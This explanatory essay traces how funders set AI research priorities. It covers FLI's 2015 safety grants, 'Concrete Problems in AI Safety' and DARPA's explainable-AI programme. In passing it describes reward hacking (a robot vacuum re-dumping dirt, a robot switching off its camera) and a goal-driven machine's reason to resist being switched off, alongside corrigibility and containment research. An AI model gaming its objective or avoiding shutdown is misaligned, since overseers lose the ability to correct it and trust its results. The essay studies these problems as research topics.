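# How funders and roadmaps choose AI research priorities, and how those choices shaped safety research

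## What a research priority is and how its influence can be judged

A research priority is a topic on which a body with money, authority or standing has publicly asked for more work. In artificial intelligence (AI), these topics now include learning methods, data analysis, computer security, keeping capable systems under human control and, more recently, whether a machine could have feelings. A priority list is a published statement of the topics a body wants pursued, whether or not any money comes with it. A roadmap is a priority list that also has an intended order, a timetable or a division of labour, and is usually produced by a government or an expert panel.

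Ministries, science councils such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and defence agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) write lists of research priorities. So do private foundations like Open Philanthropy, AI companies like OpenAI, and panels of experts who control no budget.

The most general instrument is the strategic plan, which sets a direction and mostly leaves funding to other documents. A recent example is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), a guide to organising federally funded research that Congress requires after each new National Security Strategy. It leaves budget priorities to a separate memo, in which the White House budget and science offices tell agencies what they should request money for. The two offices issue such a memo together every year, according to Boston University's *Federal Government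 Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025). The July 2026 edition, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, by the heads of the two offices (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), puts frontier AI alongside quantum technologies and advanced nuclear energy.

In a call for proposals, a funder names topics and invites applications for money to work on them. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams that would apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, as Liu reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026). A prize pays for a result instead of a plan. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert, and nobody won until the agency raised the prize and reran the race. A consensus report provides no funding. In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers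 from several countries agreed on a list of problems in AI safety.

### The terms the lists use

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Within this field, alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI control research tries to keep a system within set limits even if it is not fully aligned. Some official documents use "control" more loosely to mean any reliable steering, so the word in a government plan may not refer to this work. Scalable oversight research develops ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to check directly.

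Interpretability and explainability are easy to confuse. Interpretability means methods for finding out how a model produces its behaviour, often from its internal workings. Explainability is an older and broader term for giving users an understandable reason for a system's output. For example, a bank's software can give a refused applicant a sensible reason without anyone knowing what happened inside the model.

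Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and people use them to judge risk. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification, so its value depends on how good the specification is. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and a system could have a great deal of either sentience or intelligence without the other.

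### From a list to a paper

A topic can be dropped or changed at every stage between the list of priorities and the published result, starting with the drafting of the call. *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), studies targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. According to the paper's online appendix, the calls have two sources. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, and NIH staff look for areas where the agency has no active grants. A single call can combine the two. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included it as one item in a much broader call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses.

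The wording of priorities also changes with the government. In its 2023 budget memo, the White House put "trustworthy" AI at the top and asked agencies to fund work against AI threats to "truth, trust, and democracy", according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023). By 2026 the opening theme was American leadership in emerging technologies. An agency could keep the same AI grants and describe them differently to match.

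The people who write a list of priorities often lose control of it at the budget stage. The White House science office, OSTP, announced that agencies had 90 days after the July 2026 memo to send in action plans, and had to follow the memo in their budget requests. But Congress decides how much money they get. Liu noted that the administration that launched the $293 million call also asked Congress to cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in science that July, while its senior science adviser acknowledged that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

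Writing the call thins things out further. Spread evenly, $293 million over more than 20 challenges comes to less than $15 million each.

A priority's influence also depends on who applies and what they propose. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers from several countries described fitting their topics and methods to whatever they thought would win funding. Some wrote large proposals to bring in income and spent only a small part of it on the basic research they cared about. A scientist interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* said, "You position yourself where the funding is." None of this is fraud, but it means that a large number of proposals on a named topic is weak evidence that anyone has changed what they work on.

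Selection depends on who judges the proposals. Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying that one reason for targeted calls is that risky, innovative science may do badly in ordinary peer review. Reviewers with conventional tastes could therefore accept the most conventional reading of a call. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to experiment with alternatives to peer review, and the administration has separately proposed rules that would let political appointees approve awards, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists*.

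Funded projects can drift from the priorities they were funded to serve. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research (2023)* compared the project descriptions and resulting papers of European Union and NIH programmes. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects but had much less effect on the papers. Grant terms also matter. In a survey experiment with hypothetical grants, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, found that longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure.

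Follow-on work comes last, and it may have little to do with the original aim. Azoulay and Li point out that public grants contributed to the RSA algorithm, a foundation of modern cryptography, and to the cancer drug Gleevec, although the funders were paying for general inquiry into theoretical computer science and genetics, without requiring a useful result. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) cites an estimate that half of the patents arising from additional NIH money concern a disease other than the intended one.

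### Why influence is hard to prove

Attribution means showing that a piece of research resulted from a given priority or grant. Additionality is the part of funded work that nobody would have done without the funding. A paper can list a grant number in its acknowledgements and still have no additionality, if its authors had half written it when the call came out and would have finished it anyway.

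Funders often name topics that are already growing, which makes their influence hard to judge. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, sorted 58 million documents into about 92,000 topics and matched them to $203 billion of project funding. A topic's prominence, a measure of its visibility and momentum, explained over a third of the variation in its current or future funding. A funder who backs a topic with high momentum will probably see it grow, and will be tempted to take the credit.

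However, NIH's targeted calls don't seem to chase "hot" topics, according to Myers, which fits what the staff said about filling gaps. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics (2026)* also gives some evidence that funders back topics early. It compares eight funders' grant records with the output of a detector designed to spot emerging topics. For 56 of the 63 successful topics on the detector's list, NIH had funded a grant naming the topic before the detector flagged it, with a median lead of nearly five years. But NIH funds so many projects that some grant will mention almost any topic, and a single grant doesn't show that a topic was a priority. Topics that a funder backed but the detector had not picked did no better than topics in general. The estimated lead is also fragile, since a corrected comparison reduced it from 87.6 months to 57.6.

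Topics can also grow quickly without a change in funding. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics (2020)* compared topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics that had no winner. The prizewinning topics began their extraordinary growth in the first year after the award, yet in the subset with funding data, their NIH funding was the same before and after. Attention may cause some of the growth that people credit to grants, so a list of priorities with no budget may still have influence. This also makes it harder to isolate the effect of a budget when a list has one.

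Rejected projects also make a targeted call's influence hard to judge. Researchers can revise a failed application to an NIH targeted call and resubmit it to the agency's open competitions, but the NIH's data don't link the two versions, as Myers explains. If the project is funded there, the research isn't lost, but counting only the call's winners would miss this.

Counting acknowledgements can also understate a funder's influence. Myers and Lanahan studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and found that the recipients accounted for only 26% of the extra patents the grants led to. According to Myers, tracing citations would have missed about half of the spillovers. Searching papers for a funder's name therefore counts work that would have happened anyway and misses work by people who never had a grant.

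### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* is probably the most direct attempt to estimate the cost of redirecting research. Most NIH money goes to open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. Myers instead studied the NIH's requests for applications, each of which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children.

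Myers measured how far each call lay from a scientist's existing work with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives two texts a high score when both often use terms that are rare elsewhere. Myers scored scientists' past publications against the text of each call, which produced about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one call. The scientist applied in only about five of every 10,000 pairs.

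The statistical model then related the decision to apply to the amount of money on offer, the similarity score, and the number of rivals a scientist could expect. The model includes rivals because more money brings in more applicants, which makes a call less attractive. In one version of the model in Myers's appendix, accounting for competition raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. Even then, similarity had roughly four times the effect of money when both were on a standardised scale. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

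The elasticity here is the percentage change in a scientist's topic divided by the percentage change in expected funding that causes it. Myers estimates it at about 0.1. If a scientist expects $100,000 from an application, another $10,000, or 10% more, would shift the proposed topic by about 1%. A 30% shift would take about 300% more, or $400,000 in all.

Actual grants are larger, and so is the cost of changing what a scientist studies. The main estimate, from the abstract of an earlier version of the paper reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, an extra $1 million a year. That is a small move. For a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is about the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and going on to a vaccine against a monkey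 relative of HIV. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, puts the cost of a 30% change at roughly $4 million, which is more than the total funding in a typical funding call.

Myers also tested whether winning changed what scientists went on to publish. The study compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits, so the main difference between them was the money. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. It is less clear how long these effects last. Myers wrote in the 2019 summary that both fade after four to five years, but answered "yes" in the 2023 slides to the question of whether redirections persist. The appendix charts stop five years after the award, so this may only mean that the change lasted for most of that period.

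Targeted calls may still be worthwhile. In the published abstract, Myers suggests that more productive scientists apply to them, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But the estimates indicate that a modest amount of money will mostly attract researchers who already work close to the subject, and is unlikely to draw in established researchers from distant ones.

All of this concerns biomedicine, so applying it to AI is an inference. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and an AI researcher who changes topic may have nothing comparable to replace, which should make moving cheaper. But a university grant in AI has to compete with company salaries and computing power, which should make moving more expensive. The finding that closeness to past work matters more than money seems more likely to apply to AI than the figure of 0.1.

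### Five questions for each case

Myers had the funder's file of failed applications, which outsiders judging an AI programme almost never have. Without it, the practical approach is to follow each priority list forward and ask what it named, who wrote it, what funding followed, what the recipients produced, what continued after the funding ended, and whether the work would have happened anyway.

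Individual published grants are much better evidence of where money went than yearly totals or pledges, because a reader can check who got what and for which topic. One useful test of lasting influence is whether a field has become self-sustaining, which Ben Snodin examined in a study of academic fields that set out to develop a technology. A programme can produce good papers and still leave behind nobody who will continue the work without its support.

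Public records can't show conclusively whether the work would have happened without the funding, but they offer clues. If the winners were already publishing on the topic before the call, the money probably paid for more of the same work or sped it up. If other groups did similar work in the same years without the grant, the topic was advancing without it. The strongest sign that a grant produced work that would not otherwise have happened is a researcher who moved to the topic from another area and stayed after the money ran out. By Myers's estimates, this is also the most expensive outcome to fund.

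## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities and grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, issued the first call for proposals devoted to keeping AI safe. The institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was then about a year old and run almost entirely by volunteers. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the meeting, and 79 people took part, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute admitted no journalists and promised on its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) that nobody's remarks would be shared without permission.

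The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a document listing the research the organisers had in mind. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million and gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Here the list came before the money and helped to raise it. CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, announced that most of the donation was for technical AI research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

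### What the paper asked for

The list was published as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at Oxford, also helped run the grants. The paper lists its topics as examples, with no ranking or timetable, which makes it a priority list rather than a roadmap.

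The paper begins with economic questions: when and in what order jobs will be automated, which other markets AI might disrupt, what policies could help people who lose work, and whether measures such as GDP will still capture what matters. Its legal and ethical questions cover liability for self-driving cars, trade-offs between injury and property damage, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists.

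The technical part has four headings, each of which appears once for near-term systems and again for systems that might one day surpass people at most tasks.

Verification here means formal verification. A proof about an AI agent shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the agent's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. These assumptions are harder to write for a robot than for ordinary software, because a programmer knows how the computer works but a robot's designer only partly understands the world it acts in. One long-term question is how a system that rewrites itself could prove that its successor will be safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply certify another that reasons the way it does.

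Validity concerns whether the requirements are right, since a system can be proved to meet the wrong ones. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can keep adding to its total by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. The paper also asks how human concepts that a machine has learned from examples would carry over to radically new situations.

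The security priorities include the familiar problem of outside attackers and the more unusual question of whether engineers could contain an AI system that might itself misbehave, perhaps by designing the system and its container together.

Control concerns whether people can correct a system that is already running. A machine that picks the best actions for finishing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. Russell and colleagues asked whether designers could write its goals to remove that reason. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible".

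### Who got the money

About 300 applicants asked for roughly $100 million (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*), and reviewers invited the strongest quarter to send full proposals. In July, FLI announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams.

The 2015 round made 37 awards, of which 32 were for research projects, one was for a research centre and four were for conferences or training. The total awarded is less certain. The annual report's text gives $7.1 million, but the awards in its table add up to $6,704,830, and FLI's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The highest figure may describe the money available, since Musk's donation supplied up to $6 million for this round and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

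The table groups the awards by title and project summary. A few could sit in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human values and ethics in AI systems | 7 | $1,314,939 |
| Reliability and unfamiliar situations | 5 | $961,049 |
| Law, economics, policy and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 |
| Self-improving or superintelligent systems | 2 | $446,650 |
| Formal verification | 3 | $337,563 |
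| Security | 2 | $298,532 |
| Explaining AI decisions | 1 | $200,000 |
| Other technical projects | 5 | $473,100 |
| Strategic research centre (Nick Bostrom, Oxford) | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and training | 4 | $448,807 |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 |

Technical projects received about 60% of the total, which fits the promise in January. Economics headed the list but received only about 2% of the money, for one project on the transition to an AI economy and a conference on the future of work.

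The median award was $125,000. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy later noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Reviewers were partly responsible for the small budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) recounts that finalists were advised that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets partly explained why some strong applicants withdrew between rounds and why deep learning was under-represented. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, which were already becoming dominant in the field that year.

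### What the grantees were already doing

Myers's estimates for biomedicine suggest that modest sums mostly attract people who already work nearby. The best-known grantees fit that pattern.

Russell received the largest project award, $342,727, to study how machines could learn what people want. He had been publishing since 1998 on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out someone's goals by watching what they do. A new version of the idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, appeared during the grant period. As Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, a person and a robot play a game in which the robot's only aim is to satisfy the person, but it doesn't know at the start what the person wants.

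Russell's group then applied this to the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to its owner. If it goes ahead, the expected value is zero. If it instead announces the plan, and the owner knows the plan's true value and stops it if it is bad, the expected value is one half. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason weakens as the robot becomes surer of the goal, and it depends on the owner judging well.

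FLI's money was a small part of Russell's support. According to Open Philanthropy, by 2016 he also had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. That year Open Philanthropy gave over $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley. The centre outlasted FLI's grant, but it would probably not have existed without Open Philanthropy's larger gift.

Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in the same method. Most algorithms for inferring preferences assume that people act in their own best interests, so they would infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit prefers smoking. Evans proposed to model procrastination, impulse and bad planning so that algorithms could distinguish mistakes from preferences. The grant extended work from Evans's recently completed doctoral thesis on inferring preferences. Evans later moved to a different safety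 question, whether language models know facts about their own situation. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* records $408,971 in Open Philanthropy grants for that work.

Paul Christiano at Berkeley received only $50,000, to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without the overseer having to check each time. He had been writing publicly about this idea before the call for proposals. Under this approach, the system may wrongly predict what the overseer would say, or the overseer may not understand the task well enough to judge it. The second difficulty is now the main problem of scalable oversight.

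Some recipients said they would use their grants to continue work they had already begun. The phrase "continue our preliminary efforts" appears twice in the summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that FLI's $49,310 would pay for another year of an existing forecasting project.

Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate the grants in 2017. It thought nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the call, and that another four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway, and it thought the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy projects.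 By then FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety while continuing the researchers' existing work. It described its judgements as low-confidence, and it was evaluating its own grant with help from Dewey, who had since joined its staff. The worry about nominal safety work is probably more credible than the favorable judgements, because Open Philanthropy had an interest in reporting good results.

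### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which became far better known among machine-learning researchers than the 2015 list. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google. The paper is about accidents, in which designers had one objective in mind and the system they built did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a cleaning robot, and it has five problems:

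- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn which stray objects are rubbish without asking its owner about every one.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new ways to mop, it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
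- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems come from having the wrong objective, the third from an objective that takes too many resources to check often, and the last two from the learning process. For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that a machine-learning group could start immediately.

There are good reasons to trace "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the 2015 effort. Amodei had reviewed FLI's proposals as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and argued for 11 of them in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, whose summer programme FLI had funded, were also co-authors. Reward hacking is the same problem as in the vacuum cleaner example, and scalable oversight is close to Christiano's project. The paper cites both the open letter and the priorities paper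 as earlier calls for work on safety.

Unlike the 2015 priorities, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reads like a document from a company laboratory. It doesn't cover law, economics or weapons, and has hardly any formal verification. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) presented it as a change from earlier discussion that had been "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) noted that some of the problems were already appearing in OpenAI Gym, its software for testing learning agents, where people training such agents met them in their daily work. Safe exploration, which isn't on the 2015 list, was already a topic in reinforcement learning.

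I think several of the people and about half of the problems came through the 2015 circle, while the method came from the laboratories.

 Open Philanthropy thought it possible that its part in the grants had deepened Amodei's engagement with safety, but was not confident of it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticizes this framing. It examines three of the five problems, each through a deployed system, and focuses on the difficulties that the original categories miss.

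### Distant risks and present harms

Many researchers thought in 2015 and 2016 that talk of superintelligence distracted from existing problems. In *Transcript*, an FLI interview with Amodei and the grantee Seth Baum, Conn (2016) describes watching four White House symposia on AI in summer 2016, where speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of technology, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about an existential threat drew attention away from the discrimination that AI systems were already causing.

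Russell and colleagues argued in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" that a modest investment in safety research is justified if the chance of AI surpassing humans is not negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They wrote that few people would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible, and recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They also "vigorously" rejected the charge that their agenda was anti-AI.

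The insurance argument justifies some spending, but it doesn't show that research done now will help with machines whose design nobody yet knows. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it will. FLI grantee Owen Cotton-Barratt had a project on the trade-off between near-term and long-term work. The project summary in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* points out that future researchers can still take up long-term problems, while near-term work "has to happen now if it is to happen at all".

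The complaint is half right about the list. The paper puts near-term topics first, and most of them are ordinary computer science, law or economics. But it has no heading for biased or unfair decisions by systems already in use, and no award title mentions such decisions. The largest award, more than a fifth of the money, went to a centre under Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the argument.

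### What became of the topics

Learning human preferences grew the most, though not in the form the grants supported. In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, worked with Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips. Russell and Evans had wanted machines to infer preferences from what people do, whereas this method relied on asking people directly. Companies later used the method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Christiano's earlier $50,000 grant deserves little credit for work that needed a company's staff and computers, though the funders did pick the right person early.

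The work on reliability and security became part of mainstream machine learning. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who already worked on detecting anomalies, received $200,000 for systems that recognize when a situation is beyond their competence. In 2019 he and Dan Hendrycks published a standard test of how well image classifiers handle blurred and corrupted pictures, and many groups with no interest in superintelligence used it. Research on fooling neural networks with deliberately altered images was already growing at Google and elsewhere before the institute's call for proposals.

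Research on the mathematics of self-modifying agents declined. It depended on describing an AI system as a set of formal rules, and the systems that succeeded were large trained networks that nobody could describe that way. MIRI, the main institution doing this research, had largely turned to public communication and policy by 2024. Research on containment and corrigibility slowed for some years and picked up again once companies had systems capable enough to make it necessary.

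Some of the list's influence may have come through government. A programme director at the NSF contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, according to Open Philanthropy, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls. Open Philanthropy also thought that the interest around the grants might have contributed to DARPA's new programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of this.

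## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

DARPA's stated reasons for its explainable AI programme, known as XAI, were military, and concerned soldiers and analysts who would have to work with AI they couldn't question. XAITK, the website for the programme's software, dates the planning to 2015, so a connection with the Future of Life Institute's letter is possible, but nothing in DARPA's public papers links the two.

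DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), came out that August and described the difficulty of explaining AI systems as a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but built their own internal representations, and deep neural networks, often the most accurate, were among the hardest to explain.

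DARPA had two users in mind: an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations were false alarms, and a test operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Both would know their own field but not AI, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). The programme therefore used "explainability" in its older, broader sense. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) by David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it.

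### Teams, money and timetable

The call suggested three ways to make a model explainable. A team could alter deep learning methods so that the network learned features people could name. It could use a different kind of model with a readable structure, such as a short list of if-then rules. Or it could experiment on a model from the outside to build a simpler one that roughly imitated it.

Eleven teams built systems, each of which needed an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation effective. The teams started in May 2017 and spent 18 months on test problems they had chosen themselves. The remaining 30 months were for government evaluations, and at the end the teams were to deliver a software library.

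The programme cost far more than the Future of Life Institute's. DARPA's budget papers record $11.1 million for 2017 (*RDT&E Project Justification*, 2018), $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and a request for $26.1 million for 2020 (*RDT&E Project Justification*, 2019). The total is about $73 million before the final year, if Congress granted the request. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company that led one team, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, more than all 37 of the institute's 2015 awards combined. DARPA also supervised its teams more closely. It ruled out grants, required monthly reports on progress and spending, and told teams to expect a site visit at least once a year.

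Much of this money went to people who were already doing this kind of research. The call cited published examples of each approach it wanted, and at least five of the eleven developer teams included an institution whose researchers it had cited: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, SRI International and the University of Massachusetts. This fits the pattern Myers found in biomedicine, though there was nothing improper in DARPA looking for promising research and then paying for it.

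### How one method works

The team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN used gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM). Researchers at Georgia Tech, which was part of the team, had published the technique in October 2016, seven months before the programme started.

The method takes a picture, a trained image classifier, and a class to ask about, such as "bicycle". The classifier has to be a convolutional network, which scans a picture for features in layers. In a typical network from that period, the last of these layers produces 512 grids of 14 by 14 cells, called feature maps. Each number in a map measures how strongly one feature is present in one part of the picture.

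Grad-CAM runs the picture through the network and records the maps and the score for "bicycle". It then works backwards to find how much the score would rise if the number in each cell rose slightly. The average of these values over all the cells of a map is that map's weight. Finally, Grad-CAM multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero. If Aₖ is the k-th map and αₖ its weight, the output is

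L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the picture and lays it over the top as a heat map.

Suppose there are only two maps of four cells each. The first responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5, with 0 and 0 in its top row and 4 and 4 in its bottom row. The second responds to foliage and has a weight of −0.25, with 2 and 2 in its top row and 0 and 4 in its bottom row. The weighted sum for each top cell is −0.5, which becomes 0. The sum is 2 for the bottom left cell and 1 for the bottom right, so the heat map is brightest at the bottom left, where there is a wheel and no foliage.

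The heat map shows where the network found evidence for its answer, but not what the evidence was. The Raytheon team's other technique, which came from MIT, tried to identify the evidence by matching individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

Explanations could also improve the classifier itself. Berkeley's team built a method called Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence the network relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Matt Turek, who ran the programme by then, reported these results in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

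### Did explanations help people?

DARPA insisted on tests with people because it believed no automatic score could show whether an explanation was useful. The evaluators' template had four conditions. Some participants used the system with its explanations, some with partial explanations, and some with none, while a control group used a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. Researchers measured how satisfied people were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately, so more trust did not always count as success.

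Turek counted about 12,700 participants. Of these, 10,800 took part unsupervised, often on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 took part with a researcher. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading them could make people do worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. The slides don't report how large these effects were.

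The individual experiments had more mixed results. Oregon State's team had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw heat maps of what the agent was attending to, another saw bars showing which rewards it expected from each move, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those with no explanation. Burnett (2021), who worked on the team, concluded that no single arrangement was clearly best. The team then tried a structured review, adapted from the US Army's reviews of its exercises. Participants who followed it were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in the agent. Giving people this procedure had a much larger effect than most explanations did.

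In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked people to guess how a system would answer questions about pictures. Explanations, including Grad-CAM's heat maps, didn't improve the guesses. People guessed better when they were told the system's actual answer after each guess.

In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, a system explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar X-rays from its training data. The radiologists then predicted the algorithm's verdict better than they predicted the condition itself. The explanations conveyed how the algorithm behaved, which is useful for deciding when to rely on it, but predicting its verdict well is not evidence of better diagnosis.

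*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), a study outside the programme, tested people who judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI errs. One possible reason for the difference is that a heat map on the wrong part of a picture is an obvious warning, while a few highlighted words in a review look plausible even when the AI's answer is wrong.

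*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes problems that Charles River's team had earlier in the process. The team's agents seemed to perform well but were too brittle to be worth explaining, and participants formed wildly wrong ideas of how the AI worked and held on to them.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought that most of this effort was misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an after-the-fact explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. If a simplified explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it can't tell which.

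DARPA had assumed that people must usually trade accuracy for explainability, and illustrated this with a graph comparing techniques. Rudin reprinted the graph and pointed out that it was not based on data. Gunning and Aha called it "notional". Rudin saw little or no trade-off for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and criminal record. Courts in some American states use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues matched its accuracy with a model that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

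DARPA's 2016 call cited a method for learning rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop, and several teams built models with readable structures. But *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, judged that the programme mostly produced after-the-fact explanations of single decisions by deep networks, the approach Rudin opposed.

Other researchers then tested some of these explanation methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers (Adebayo et al., 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). Some popular methods still drew almost the same heat map, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed this test, but one of its variants failed.

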